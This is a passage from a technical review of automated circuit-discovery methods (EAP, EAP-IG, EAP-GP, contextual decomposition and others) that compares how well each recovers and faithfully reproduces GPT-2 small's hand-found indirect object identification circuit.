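This choice of corrupted prompt limits what either gradient method can find. The two prompts are identical up to the second "John", and GPT-2 small's heads can't attend to later words, so every activation before that word is the same in both runs. The previous token heads are known to act at the word just after the first "John". Their difference vector there is zero, so EAP and EAP-IG both score their contribution at that position as zero.

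With m = 1, the only point is the clean prompt, and EAP-IG is the same as EAP. Hanna and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 steps on three tasks, including IOI. Two steps produced an unfaithful circuit on the task where the model completes a year with a later one, but all larger step counts gave similar results. They chose five steps, which makes EAP-IG about five times slower than EAP.

Integrated gradients normally needs 20 to 300 steps to come within 5% of the exact integral. Hanna and colleagues suggest that finding a circuit may not require an accurate integral. They also point out that a clean and a corrupted sentence are probably much closer together than a photograph and its usual baseline, a black image.

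With so few steps, the score depends on which end point is included. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts from k = 0 to m − 1, so it includes the corrupted prompt and leaves out the clean one. In the example with min(1, 2t), this gives 1.2 instead of 0.8.

### Why KL divergence now works

EAP can't use KL divergence because its gradient is zero when the output matches the clean output. On a blended prompt, the output differs from the clean one, so the gradient is generally not zero.

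In the previous section's example, the divergence was 0.04 · s² when an edge had moved a fraction s of the way from its clean to its corrupted value. The slope is therefore 0.08 · s. With five steps, the method measures the slope at s = 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and the average is 0.032, close to the true effect of 0.04.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Patching* that KL divergence loses the direction of an effect, so EAP-IG may omit components that work against the right answer. The risk may be smaller on IOI because "Mary" is already less probable on a blended prompt than on the clean one. Corrupting a name mover therefore moves the output further from the clean distribution, while corrupting a negative name mover moves it closer. The two kinds of head should get scores of opposite sign, and ranking by absolute value can keep both.

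### Greedy selection

Keeping the k highest-scoring edges, as Syed and colleagues did, can leave some of them disconnected from the rest of the circuit. Hanna and colleagues instead build the circuit backwards from the output:

1. Start with the output node and no edges.
2. List every unused edge that leads into a node already in the circuit.
3. Add the edge with the highest absolute score, along with its sender if the circuit doesn't contain it yet.
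4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the circuit has n edges.

The following invented scores show the difference.

| Edge | Absolute score |
|---|---|
| 9.9 → output | 0.90 |
| Embeddings → 8.6 | 0.60 |
| Embeddings → 3.0 | 0.55 |
| 8.6 → 9.9 | 0.50 |

With a limit of three edges, the top-k rule takes the first three rows, which contain no complete path from the embeddings to the output. Greedy search also starts with 9.9 → output. It can't add either embedding edge next, because neither 8.6 nor 3.0 is in the circuit yet. It adds 8.6 → 9.9 instead, and then embeddings → 8.6, which completes a path from the embeddings to the output.

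Greedy search ensures that every node in the circuit leads to the output, but some nodes may have no input. These nodes would receive only corrupted values, so Hanna and colleagues delete them, then delete any nodes that this leaves without inputs or outputs. Searching forwards from the embeddings would guarantee inputs but not outputs. Finding the best circuit that satisfies both conditions is probably NP-hard, so a fast exact algorithm is unlikely to exist.

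Deleting these nodes can remove a whole circuit, as happened to EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges on a subject-verb agreement task. Even so, Hanna and colleagues found that greedy search gives more faithful circuits than the top-k rule.

### Overlap with the reference circuit

To compare their circuits with the hand-found IOI circuit, Hanna and colleagues returned to Syed and colleagues' procedure. They took the top n edges, for n from 1 to 200, without deleting disconnected nodes, and left out MLPs because the hand-found circuit doesn't include them. They measured recall (the true-positive rate) and precision (the share of selected components that belong to the hand-found circuit). Wrong edges show up in precision even when they barely change the false-positive rate.

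On IOI edges, EAP and EAP-IG have similar precision and recall. On nodes, EAP-IG does better at low recall but slips slightly at high recall. Hanna and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG recovers hand-found circuits better than EAP does. Their results support this for the task with years, but barely for IOI. The paper gives precision-recall curves but no ROC AUCs, so we can't compare its results directly with the ROC AUCs for ACDC, subnetwork probing and head importance scoring.

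Zhang and colleagues used average precision to measure how well each method recovers the 26 reference heads. They ranked all 144 heads by the sum of the absolute scores of each head's edges, then averaged the precision at each reference head's place in the ranking. A random ranking gets about 0.18. EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-IG with KL divergence all scored between 0.86 and 0.89, and the ten heads that EAP-IG ranked highest were all in the reference circuit. The gradient methods are therefore good at finding the heads, but using integrated gradients makes little difference.

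*CircuitKIT* also found no difference between EAP and EAP-IG, using a shorter list of 15 canonical heads. Each method had nine of them among its 15 top-scoring nodes. One of the other six nodes was the first MLP, which couldn't match because the list contains only heads.

### Faithfulness on IOI

Hanna and colleagues consider faithfulness a better test than overlap, partly because an EAP circuit can contain 90% of the reference nodes and have zero faithfulness. They built IOI circuits of 30 to 2,000 edges, replaced everything else with corrupted activations, and rescaled the resulting logit difference:

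faithfulness = (circuit's logit difference − 0.03) / (3.80 − 0.03)

A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model on clean prompts, and 0 means it matches the full model on corrupted ones. For comparison, they also built circuits from exact activation patching scores for every edge.

With logit difference as the loss, EAP and EAP-IG both level off near 0.6 (a logit difference of about 2.3), while the circuits from exact patching soon pass 0.8 (about 3.0). Averaging gradients over five points leaves most of the gap, so flat gradients at the clean prompt can't be the main reason EAP falls short on IOI.

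When KL divergence is the loss, EAP-IG no longer does worse than exact patching. This alone doesn't show that KL divergence improved EAP-IG's circuits, because the exact patching scores also depend on the loss.

Integrated gradients helped more on other tasks. When GPT-2 small had to name a capital's country, EAP-IG's faithfulness was at least 0.2 higher than EAP's at every circuit size. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges. EAP gave a low score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, which is essential for that task.

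EAP-IG improves on EAP even though it approximates exact patching more closely in only some respects. Across the six tasks, EAP-IG's scores correlated above 0.8 with the exact scores, and EAP's correlation was always lower. But EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller, and EAP's ranking of all the edges agreed better with the exact ranking. EAP-IG's ranking generally agreed better only among the top 50 or so edges. These edges have the most influence on a small circuit, while the order of the tens of thousands of unimportant edges hardly matters.

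### Variants of the method

The simplest alternative that Hanna and colleagues tested uses no blended prompts. It averages the gradient on the clean prompt and the gradient on the corrupted prompt:

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ½ [∂L(z)/∂zᵥ + ∂L(z′)/∂zᵥ]

EAP-IG outperformed this average only on subject-verb agreement, so the intermediate points brought no advantage on IOI. The average is still a cruder estimate in principle. For min(1, 2t), it happens to give the true change, (0 + 2)/2 = 1. For min(1, 4t), it gives 2, twice the true change, while EAP-IG with five steps gives 0.8. EAP-IG with two steps gives zero for min(1, 4t) because it uses only the halfway point and the clean prompt, which are both on the flat part. This may be why two steps performed worse than the plain average in Hanna and colleagues' tests.

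Two other variants blend activations inside the network instead of embeddings. The variant from Marks and colleagues' (2024) work on circuits of finer-grained features handles the layers one at a time, so it takes longer in deeper models. It performed about as well as EAP-IG. The AutoCircuit library's variant blends all nodes at once and is faster, but EAP-IG performed better on every task except IOI.

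### EAP-GP and its path

*EAP-GP* identifies a weakness in the straight path between the two prompts. For an edge in the IOI task, its authors found that the gradient was close to zero in the first and last fifths of the path, so some of EAP-IG's few steps contribute almost nothing. Their method, EAP with GradPath, chooses a path that depends on the model. It begins at the clean input x, and each step moves in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output G closer to its output on the corrupted input x′:

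next point = current point − g / ‖g‖, where g is the gradient of ‖G(current point) − G(x′)‖²

The method averages the gradient of the loss along this path and multiplies the average by the usual difference vector. Every step has length 1, and the rule does not ensure that the path reaches the corrupted input. The estimate may therefore not converge to the true change as the number of steps grows, whereas it does in the straight-path example.

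The paper reports faithfulness on IOI for circuits of seven sizes. EAP-IG and EAP-GP use five steps at every size. The edge counts below are approximate.

| Edges kept | EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (0.7%) | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| 325 (1.0%) | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| 422 (1.3%) | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 520 (1.6%) | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 617 (1.9%) | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 715 (2.2%) | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
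| 812 (2.5%) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

These results agree with Hanna and colleagues' finding that the faithfulness of EAP and EAP-IG levels off near 0.6. They also show that integrated gradients help before the plateau. At 325 edges, EAP-IG reaches a faithfulness of 0.43, while EAP's circuit has none. *EAP-GP* attributes EAP's failure partly to heads without inputs, because deleting them leaves nothing of the circuit.

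The paper highlights EAP-GP's lead of 18 percentage points over EAP-IG, but this lead appears only at the largest circuit size in the table. At 325, 422 and 617 edges, the two methods score almost the same. The paper also reports that EAP-GP's score on IOI falls when the circuit grows from 2.5% to 2.8% of the edges, so the highlighted result is close to a peak. The paper suggests that selecting by absolute score may add components that harm performance. Negative name movers would have this effect, and if those are the components being added, the larger circuit would score lower but be more complete.

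The new path doesn't clearly improve agreement with the hand-found circuit. On IOI, EAP-GP's precision starts lower than the other two methods' and improves slightly once recall passes 0.8 for nodes or 0.25 for edges. In *CircuitKIT*'s test, EAP-GP found 10 of the 15 canonical heads, one more than either EAP or EAP-IG.

*CircuitKIT* also reports a faithfulness ranking that contradicts the one in the table. When it kept 70% of the nodes and replaced the rest with zeros, the circuits scored 0.88 for EAP, 0.70 for EAP-IG and 0.22 for EAP-GP. In the toolkit's patching test, all three scored a perfect 1.00. The two papers differ in whether they select nodes or edges, how large the circuits are and what replaces the removed activations, so neither result shows which method is best. But the advantage that *EAP-GP* reports evidently doesn't hold in every test of a circuit.

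### How much the circuit depends on the prompts

EAP-IG can return a different circuit when researchers draw a new sample of prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) attributes part of this instability to the model itself. In GPT-2 small, the importance scores on IOI vary from prompt to prompt even when they are computed with exact interventions instead of gradients. Averaging over a limited sample leaves some of this variation, so a small change in an edge's score can move it across the cutoff and add it to the circuit or remove it.

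*CircuitKIT* measured the effect on IOI by running EAP-IG on three samples. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared 80% of the nodes that appeared in either. The circuits' size accounts for much of this overlap, because each kept 70% of all nodes, and two random selections of that size would share about 54%. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) tests CEAP, a successor to EAP-IG, on several tasks and models, including IOI and GPT-2 small. CEAP's circuits generally overlap between samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and they are similarly faithful.

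Changing the form of the sentences has a larger effect. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* used EAP-IG to find a separate circuit, containing 5% of the model's edges, for each of several versions of IOI. The versions differed in features such as the number of people or the sentence structure. For seven pairs of versions in GPT-2 small, the paper then ran each circuit on the other version's prompts. In six pairs, only one of the two circuits was about as faithful as the circuit found on those prompts, and in the seventh neither was. EAP-IG's score against the 26 heads may therefore depend on how closely its prompts resemble the 15 templates that Wang and colleagues used.

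## Contextual decomposition

Contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T) ranks heads by splitting each head's output into two parts and computing how much of each part reaches later components. It doesn't patch edges one at a time, as ACDC does, or estimate the effects of such patches from gradients, as the attribution methods do. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* that CD-T recovers hand-found circuits better than ACDC and EAP do.

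The approach comes from work on LSTMs, neural networks that read a sentence one word at a time. In 2018, Murdoch, Liu and Yu split each of an LSTM's internal states into a part that came from chosen words and a part from everything else, which let them measure how much those words contributed to a prediction. CD-T does the same for the output of an attention head.

### Two parts of a head's output

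CD-T needs the average activation M(s) of each head s over a set of comparison prompts. If the head's activation on an IOI prompt is a(s), the two parts are

relevant part β = a(s) − M(s)

irrelevant part γ = M(s)

For example, if head 9.9 outputs (2.0, 0.5) on the sentence about Mary and John and its average output is (0.4, 0.6), then β = (1.6, −0.1) and γ = (0.4, 0.6). Mean ablation would remove β and leave γ.

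CD-T carries both parts forward through every layer between the head and a chosen target, which can be the logits or another head. At each step, the two parts add up to the model's true activation. Hsu and colleagues describe their equations as free of approximation, which is correct for this sum. But when a layer mixes the two parts, there is more than one reasonable way to divide the result, so the relevant part that reaches the target can differ from the change that an ablation would cause.

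For IOI, M(s) is the average over ABC sentences, which have three unrelated names. This average serves the same purpose as the corrupted prompt in activation patching. CD-T relies on hand-written examples more than Hsu and colleagues suggest, because Wang and colleagues designed the ABC sentences for this task. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) note that ordinary text has no obvious equivalent to these sentences. For sentiment classification, they instead average over ordinary examples, with equal numbers from each class. This would work poorly on IOI because every ordinary example repeats a name, so the repetition would become part of the average and β would no longer contain it.

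### Linear layers and MLPs

A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b. The product is easy to divide, since W(β + γ) = Wβ + Wγ. The bias comes from neither part, so CD-T shares it between them in proportion to their sizes:

new β = Wβ + b · |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

new γ = Wγ + b · |Wγ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

With Wβ = 3, Wγ = 1 and b = 2, the relevant part gets three quarters of the bias and becomes 4.5, and the irrelevant part becomes 1.5. They add up to the layer's true output of 6 and keep their 3 to 1 ratio, which is the purpose of the rule. However, ablating the relevant input would reduce the output by only 3, from 6 to 1 + 2 = 3, rather than by 4.5.

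The rule preserves the ratio only if the two parts have the same sign. If Wγ is −1 instead of 1, the parts become 4.5 and −0.5, and the ratio of their sizes rises from 3 to 9. Over many layers, opposite signs can make the calculation unstable. Wherever the signs differ, Hsu and colleagues therefore set one part to zero and the other to their sum, so 4.5 and −0.5 might become 4 and 0.

MLPs also contain a nonlinear function. The first version of the paper, which Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2024) titled *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers*, gives the rule for ReLU, a simpler relative of the function in GPT-2 small:

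new β = ½ · [ReLU(β) + ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(γ)]

The rule averages ReLU(β), which is what the relevant part β would produce alone, and ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(γ), which is what β adds when the irrelevant part γ is already there. For β = 3 and γ = −1, these are 3 and 2, so the new relevant part is 2.5.

CD-T doesn't use gradients, so a flat gradient can't make it miss a head. It can still miss redundant heads, as the earlier toy model shows. That model outputs 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), and both heads output 1. If head a is the source and its average is 0, the relevant part β and the irrelevant part γ are both −1 before the bias of 1 is added. Splitting the bias equally makes both −0.5, so every ReLU term in the rule is zero and no relevant part reaches the output.

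### Attention

To decompose an attention head between the source and the target, CD-T first uses the linear rule to split each query, key and value. It then counts as relevant only what the relevant parts produce by themselves:

relevant score = β_query · β_key / √d

relevant weights = softmax(relevant scores)

relevant output = Σ relevant weight × β_value

Here d is the dimension of a key vector, and the sum runs over the positions that the head can attend to. The irrelevant part is whatever remains of the head's true scores, weights and output.

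This rule treats every interaction between a relevant part and an irrelevant part as irrelevant. For example, suppose the query and key each have a single entry (d = 1), the query is 2 + 1 (relevant plus irrelevant), and the key is 0 + 3. The true score is 3 × 3 = 9, but the relevant score is 2 × 0 = 0. Ablating the relevant part of the query would lower the score from 9 to 3, yet CD-T attributes none of the score to the source.

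The S-inhibition heads act in this way, by changing the name movers' queries at the last word. If the source is head 8.6 at the last word, the keys and values at "Mary" contain nothing from it, because information can't flow backwards in the sentence. Under the equations, any effect of 8.6 on how much 9.9 attends to "Mary" counts as irrelevant. Head 8.6 can have a relevant effect on 9.9 only through what 9.9 copies from the last word. Even the weight on that copied information is artificial, because the relevant scores at all the earlier words are zero, and softmax gives equal weights to equal scores, however unevenly the head really attends.

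Hsu and colleagues still found three of the four S-inhibition heads by looking for heads relevant to the name movers. The score can evidently identify these heads, but by these equations it doesn't measure the mechanism that makes them important in the circuit found by hand.

The first version of the paper used a simpler rule that split only the values and left the attention weights whole, so a head's relevant output was its true attention weights times β_value. Hsu and colleagues wrote that this was easier to implement and gave reliable results. They had tested it on BERT, not on GPT-2 small, so those results don't show whether the newer rule is better for IOI.

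### The relevance score and the backward search

When the target is the model's output, the relevance of a source head is usually the task metric computed from β alone. For IOI, this is the head's contribution to the logit difference. When the targets are other heads, the relevance of a source s to a set of targets T is

R(s, T) = Σ ‖β_t‖ / ‖γ_t‖, summed over the targets t in T

where ‖·‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. If the parts that arrive at a target are β = (0.6, −0.3) and γ = (1.0, 2.0), the relevance is 0.9/3.0 = 0.3.

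Reversing the sign of β would give the same 0.3, so a head that works against the right answer can rank as highly as one that helps. Nur'aini and colleagues consider this a defect for choosing which heads to train when adapting a model to another language. They instead use a signed score, the relevant contribution to the correct label minus the average contribution to the other labels. On IOI, such a score would put the negative name movers at the bottom of the ranking.

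The search itself resembles the way Wang and colleagues traced the circuit back from the logits:

1. Make the model's output the target.
2. For every head upstream of the target, split its output into β and γ, carry both forward to the target, and compute the relevance.
3. Divide each relevance by the average size of the scores in that head's layer.
4. Select the heads with the highest scores and add them to the circuit.
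5. Prune the selection by removing heads whose removal improves the task metric.
6. Stop if the circuit performs well enough or no better than in the last round. Otherwise, make the selected heads the new targets and return to step 2.

The search returns a set of heads but not the connections between them. A head's relevance combines its direct effect on the target with its effects through other components, and the search doesn't separate the two.

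Step 3 has the same purpose as the normalisation in head importance scoring and a similar side effect, which is that heads score lower when they share a layer with other relevant heads. A head with all the relevance in its layer would score 12, but if the six reference heads in layer 10 had equal relevance and the other six had none, each reference head would score 2.

Step 5 conflicts with the unsigned score because removing the two negative name movers raises the logit difference, so a search that found these heads in step 4 could then delete them. Hsu and colleagues say that simply pruning the least influential heads was often sufficient and that some tasks needed no pruning. They also list pruning negative heads among the settings that still take some effort to tune. Whether CD-T returns the negative heads on IOI therefore depends on how one prunes, or on whether one scores the ranking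 before pruning.

### Recovery of the reference heads

For the IOI test, Hsu and colleagues searched with 25 prompts from mixed templates and evaluated on another 100. They considered only attention heads and left every MLP intact. This makes the task easier because MLPs can't take up places in the circuit. *CircuitKIT* scored MLPs alongside heads in its own version of CD-T and found none of its 15 canonical heads among the 15 top-scoring nodes.

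To trace a ROC curve, Hsu and colleagues varied the cutoff for selecting heads in each round from the 90th to the 99th percentile. In the first round, when all 144 heads are candidates, the 90th percentile selects about 14 heads and the 99th selects one or two. They describe the curve only in terms of this cutoff and don't say whether they pruned the circuits before scoring them.

The paper's main result is an average area under the curve of 97% over three tasks: IOI, the task where GPT-2 small completes a year with a later one, and the Python documentation task. The paper shows the IOI result only as a dot on a plot, but the average sets a lower limit on it. Allowing for rounding, the three areas add up to at least 2.895. The other two can't exceed 1 each, so the IOI area must be at least 0.895.

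That is higher than 0.880, the best node-level area in Conmy and colleagues' comparison on IOI, but the gap means little because those curves used the pessimistic rule and a different range of cutoffs. Hsu and colleagues ran two baselines themselves, EAP and ACDC, which allow a fairer comparison. On IOI, CD-T had the largest area and EAP was slightly behind. ACDC did no better than the other methods on any task and often took hours where CD-T took seconds.

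Three choices limit what this comparison can show:

- **Nodes instead of edges.** Hsu and colleagues ran ACDC and EAP at node level, to match CD-T. Both methods were designed to select edges, and for EAP this removes its main difference from head importance scoring.
- **No integrated gradients.** They left out EAP-IG because it performs about as well as EAP on these tasks and takes longer. Hanna and colleagues' overlap results support this decision for IOI but not for the task with years, where CD-T's lead might have been smaller.
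- **No pruning methods.** They excluded these partly because ACDC, which they ran with KL divergence, had already outperformed pruning. On IOI, its lead over subnetwork probing was small even with that objective.

### An error in the printed answer key

The appendix lists the 26 heads used as the ground truth for the IOI curve. Twenty-five of them match Wang and colleagues' circuit, but the list has 11.0 instead of the negative name mover 11.10. This is probably a typo, since the same appendix correctly names 11.10 as a negative name mover a few lines later. The paper doesn't show whether the code that computed the areas also used the wrong head.

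If it did, the effect would be modest. There are 26 × 118 = 3,068 pairs of a reference head and another head, and the area under the curve is the fraction of pairs in which the reference head ranks higher. A method that ranks all 26 true reference heads above the other 118 would score 1 with the correct key. The wrong key counts 11.0 as a reference head instead of 11.10. In the worst case, the method ranks 11.10 first and 11.0 last, and every pair that includes either of them comes out wrong. The other 25 × 117 = 2,925 pairs are still right, so the area is 0.953.

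An error of up to 0.047 could matter in a comparison as close as the one between CD-T and EAP. But it would lower the score of any method that ranks 11.10 highly. Hsu and colleagues attribute CD-T's lead partly to its success with negative heads, so correcting the key would more likely widen that lead than reverse it.

### A walk-through guided by the known circuit

Besides running the automatic search, Hsu and colleagues analyzed IOI step by step, using Wang and colleagues' findings to decide which positions in the sentence to examine. At each step, they computed the relevance of every head at one position and looked for high values on a heatmap.

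The search started from the output and found all three name movers, both negative name movers and three backup name movers. A search for heads relevant to the name movers at the last word then found three S-inhibition heads. At the second mention of the repeated name, the heads most relevant to the S-inhibition heads included three induction heads and the duplicate token head 3.0. At the word after the first mention, the previous token head 4.11 stood out, and head 2.2 was a strong candidate.

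| Class | Reference heads found | Reference heads not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | – |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | – |
| Backup name mover | 10.2, 10.6, 10.10 | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 11.2, 11.9 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.10 | 8.6 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Duplicate token | 3.0 | 0.1, 0.10 |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | – |

Altogether, this is 17 of the 26 heads. In place of the induction head 6.9, they found 5.10, which isn't in the reference circuit. Head 3.0 was so much more relevant to the induction heads than 0.1 and 0.10 that it mostly obscured their signal. A fixed cutoff on the relevance score would have trouble here, because one very strong head makes the others in its class look unimportant.

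Hsu and colleagues already knew which heads and positions to look for, so these 17 heads don't measure how well the automatic method performs. Hsu and colleagues also mention several other heads with high relevance that are not in the reference circuit, and someone who didn't know the circuit would have had to decide whether to include them. The walk-through does show that heads from all seven classes get high relevance scores when the score is computed for the right target at the right position. An automatic run that treats each head as one node for the whole sentence, as in the comparison with ACDC and EAP, doesn't have that guidance.

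### Faithfulness

Hsu and colleagues also tested how well the circuits perform the task. They computed each head's importance before pruning, added heads to an empty circuit in order of importance, and ablated the rest. They rescaled the logit difference as Hanna and colleagues did, except that a score of 0 corresponds to a model with every head ablated. They left the MLPs intact, so a score of 1 means only that the selected heads contribute as much to the task as all 144 do.

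On all three tasks, CD-T's circuits reached a faithfulness of 1 with fewer nodes than EAP's. Hsu and colleagues left ACDC out because ranking individual nodes with it would have taken too long. For CD-T's circuits, mean ablation and zero ablation gave similar results on IOI, while mean ablation tended to give higher faithfulness on the other tasks.

A circuit that reaches a faithfulness of 1 early may not fully reproduce the model's computation. Hsu and colleagues point out that faithfulness can exceed 1 when a circuit lacks some of the harmful heads. A growing IOI circuit could therefore pass through 1 when it has enough name movers but still lacks the negative name movers. Its logit difference would then match the model's but be computed differently.

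The circuits found by hand outperformed CD-T's and EAP's circuits of the same size. On IOI, this suggests that the heads the automatic methods chose in place of reference heads were less useful for the task, at least under this type of ablation. If so, a circuit that overlapped more with the reference would also have performed better.

### Comparison with random circuits

Hsu and colleagues also tested whether a circuit found by CD-T is more faithful than circuits of various sizes made of randomly chosen nodes. For IOI, the CD-T circuit was more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits containing up to about 60% of the model's nodes. The abstract describes this result as circuits being "80% more faithful", but the figure is the share of random circuits that were less faithful than the CD-T circuit, not the size of the difference.

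Hsu and colleagues repeated the sampling ten times. If this means ten random circuits at each size, then 80% is eight wins out of ten, and the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Random circuits are also a fairly weak baseline on IOI. One with 60% of the nodes has only a 22% chance of including all three name movers at the last word, although backup name movers can partly replace them.

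The size of the IOI circuit is more striking, at just 0.4% of the nodes. In this test, Hsu and colleagues treated a head at each position as a separate node, which CD-T allows. The example sentence about Mary and John has 14 tokens, so there would be 144 × 14 = 2,016 nodes, and 0.4% of them is about eight. Each of the 26 heads in the hand-found circuit is active at one position, so that circuit has 26 nodes, or 1.3% of the total.

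A circuit with eight nodes can include at most eight of the 26 reference heads, a true-positive rate of 0.31. Circuits for longer sentences have more nodes, but even at 25 tokens the circuit would have only about 14. The CD-T circuit that Hsu and colleagues judged most faithful on IOI must therefore omit many of the reference heads, even though the method's ranking of heads has an area under the curve of at least 0.895.

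## Which classes of heads are found and which are missed

Published results for individual classes are incomplete, but they agree that gradient methods rank the name movers and S-inhibition heads near the top, and the induction and duplicate token heads lower. They also agree that the backup name movers are the hardest class to find, and that a method's objective mainly determines whether it finds the negative name movers.

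The classes differ in size, so missing one can lower a method's score a little or a lot. A method that finds every head except the backup and negative name movers recovers only 16 of the 26, a true-positive rate of 0.62, even if it makes no other mistake. The area under its ROC curve depends on where it ranks the other ten heads. The area is (16 + 10 × ½)/26 = 0.81 if they are scattered at random among the 118 heads outside the circuit, and 0.62 if they come last.

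### What else a method may select

A method's score against the reference heads depends on which other components compete with them for a place. Bian and colleagues gave their method, IBCircuit, only the 144 heads to choose from. IBCircuit mixes each head's output h with random noise ε that has the same mean and variance:

output passed on = λ · h + (1 − λ) · ε

Training adjusts the values of λ to let in as much noise as possible while keeping the KL divergence from the full model low. The heads with the least noise form the circuit. Bian and colleagues tried ten cutoffs, from 10% to 100% of the heads, and joined the points by the pessimistic rule. On IOI, IBCircuit had a larger area under the curve than subnetwork probing, ACDC and attribution patching. On the task where the model completes a year with a later one, it did worse than ACDC.

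In the CircuitKIT paper, *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) ranked all 156 heads and MLPs together as nodes. They ran six algorithms on 256 IOI prompts and evaluated the circuits on another 256. They compared each algorithm's 15 highest-scoring nodes with their list of 15 canonical heads.

| Algorithm | Canonical heads in its top 15 | Where its top 15 nodes are |
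|---|---|---|
| EAP-GP | 10 | Mostly middle and late heads, plus the first MLP |
| EAP | 9 | Mostly middle and late heads, plus the first MLP |
| EAP-IG | 9 | Mostly middle and late heads, plus the first MLP |
| IBCircuit | 5 | Not described |
| ACDC | 2 | All 12 heads of layer 10 and three other heads |
| CD-T | 0 | All 12 MLPs and three heads |

ACDC appears to do barely better than chance, since 15 nodes chosen at random would include 1.4 of the canonical heads on average. But layer 10 contains six of the 26 reference heads: the name mover 10.0, the negative name mover 10.7, and the backups 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10. A selection that includes the whole layer therefore has at least these six. Only two heads counted as matches, so the list of 15 must omit at least four of the six. The classes that Seth and colleagues name don't include negative name movers, and if the list contains 10.0,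 it can contain at most one of the layer's four backups.

This test is therefore a poor measure of how well the methods find backup and negative heads. It probably also understates the gradient methods' success, because some of the heads that didn't match may be among the 26. ACDC's six heads are also weak evidence of success, because it selected the other half of the layer too. Seth and colleagues attribute ACDC's low score to converting a set of edges into a fixed number of nodes.

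CD-T's zero is based on only three heads, because every MLP in the model ranked above all the other heads. Seth and colleagues' version of CD-T uses only clean prompts, whereas Hsu and colleagues' original subtracts each head's average output on ABC sentences. Without those sentences, the method has no obvious way to separate how the model handles a repeated name from how it processes any sentence. This may explain why general-purpose MLPs ranked so high.

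*S^3martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) adds even more candidates by treating every MLP neuron as a node. GPT-2 small has 36,864 of them, so heads make up only 0.4% of the nodes, and a random selection of 200 nodes would contain 0.14 reference heads on average. At circuit sizes from 50 to 200 nodes, exact activation patching and the paper's own method, which trains a mask for every node, recovered the most of the IOI circuit. Existing methods that train masks did especially badly, even with 200 nodes.

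All of these sizes are large enough to include all 26 heads, so the methods missed heads because of what they selected. Zheng and colleagues also removed any selected node that was not connected to the input or the output, which left IBCircuit with no circuit in their main comparison on GPT-2 small. IBCircuit did best when it could choose only heads, found a third of the canonical heads when it could also choose MLPs, and failed when it could also choose neurons. The implementations also differ, so the wider choice of components may not be the only cause. Ranking a neuron above a reference head isn't necessarily a mistake, because Wang and colleagues left MLPs out of their search.

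### Where the gradient methods rank each class

Zhang and colleagues' comparison is the most useful of these for individual classes because they ranked only heads and scored them against all 26 IOI heads. They compared the EAP methods with their own method, spectral circuit analysis (SCA), which needs no corrupted prompts. SCA computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights on several paraphrases of each sentence. It then uses singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, to extract what these gradients have in common. A head scores highly if it accounts for a large share of the common directions and the gradients in its layer are consistent across sentences.

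SCA ranked the three name movers at 2.3 on average and the four S-inhibition heads at 5.8. The two classes therefore fill almost exactly the first seven places, which would give averages of 2 and 5.5 if the name movers all came first. EAP-IG's averages for the two classes were 6.3 and 6.8.

EAP-IG's top ten heads were all in the reference circuit, so we can also use these averages to infer something about the other classes. The ranks of its three name movers add up to 19 and those of its four S-inhibition heads to 27, for a total of 46. The ranks from 1 to 10 add up to 55, so if all seven heads are in the top ten, the ranks of the other three add up to 9, an average of third place. Zhang and colleagues don't identify these three heads, but EAP-IG evidently ranks some heads from other classes above most of the name movers.

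Further down the ranking, the EAP methods do better than SCA. SCA's average precision is 0.694, compared with 0.86 to 0.89 for the EAP methods. Most of this gap comes from about the 15th to 50th places, where the EAP methods find induction and duplicate token heads that SCA misses. SCA is good at finding the heads that make the final choice between the names, but worse at finding those that detect the repetition.

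### The classes side by side

The table below shows what the studies report for each class of heads. The CD-T counts come from a guided walk-through by Hsu and colleagues, so they are not comparable with results from an automatic search.

| Class | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance scoring | EAP | EAP-IG | CD-T (guided) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | Found | Not reported | Not reported | Near the top | Average rank 6.3 | 3 of 3 |
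| S-inhibition | Found | Not reported | Not reported | Near the top | Average rank 6.8 | 3 of 4 |
| Induction | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Around ranks 15–50 | Around ranks 15–50 | 3 of 4 |
| Duplicate token | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Around ranks 15–50 | Around ranks 15–50 | 1 of 3 |
| Previous token | Found at a low threshold | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 2 of 2 |
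| Backup name mover | Four, along with all of layer 10 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Little better than chance | 3 of 8 |
| Negative name mover | Only with KL divergence and a low threshold | Tends to miss them | Not reported | Edge scores mostly positive | Not reported | 2 of 2 |

Nearly half of the 42 cells have no result. Every cell for head importance scoring is empty because the comparison by Conmy and colleagues gives only overall scores for that method. Overall scores can't fill the empty cells, since two methods with the same AUC may miss entirely different heads.

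### When either of two heads is enough

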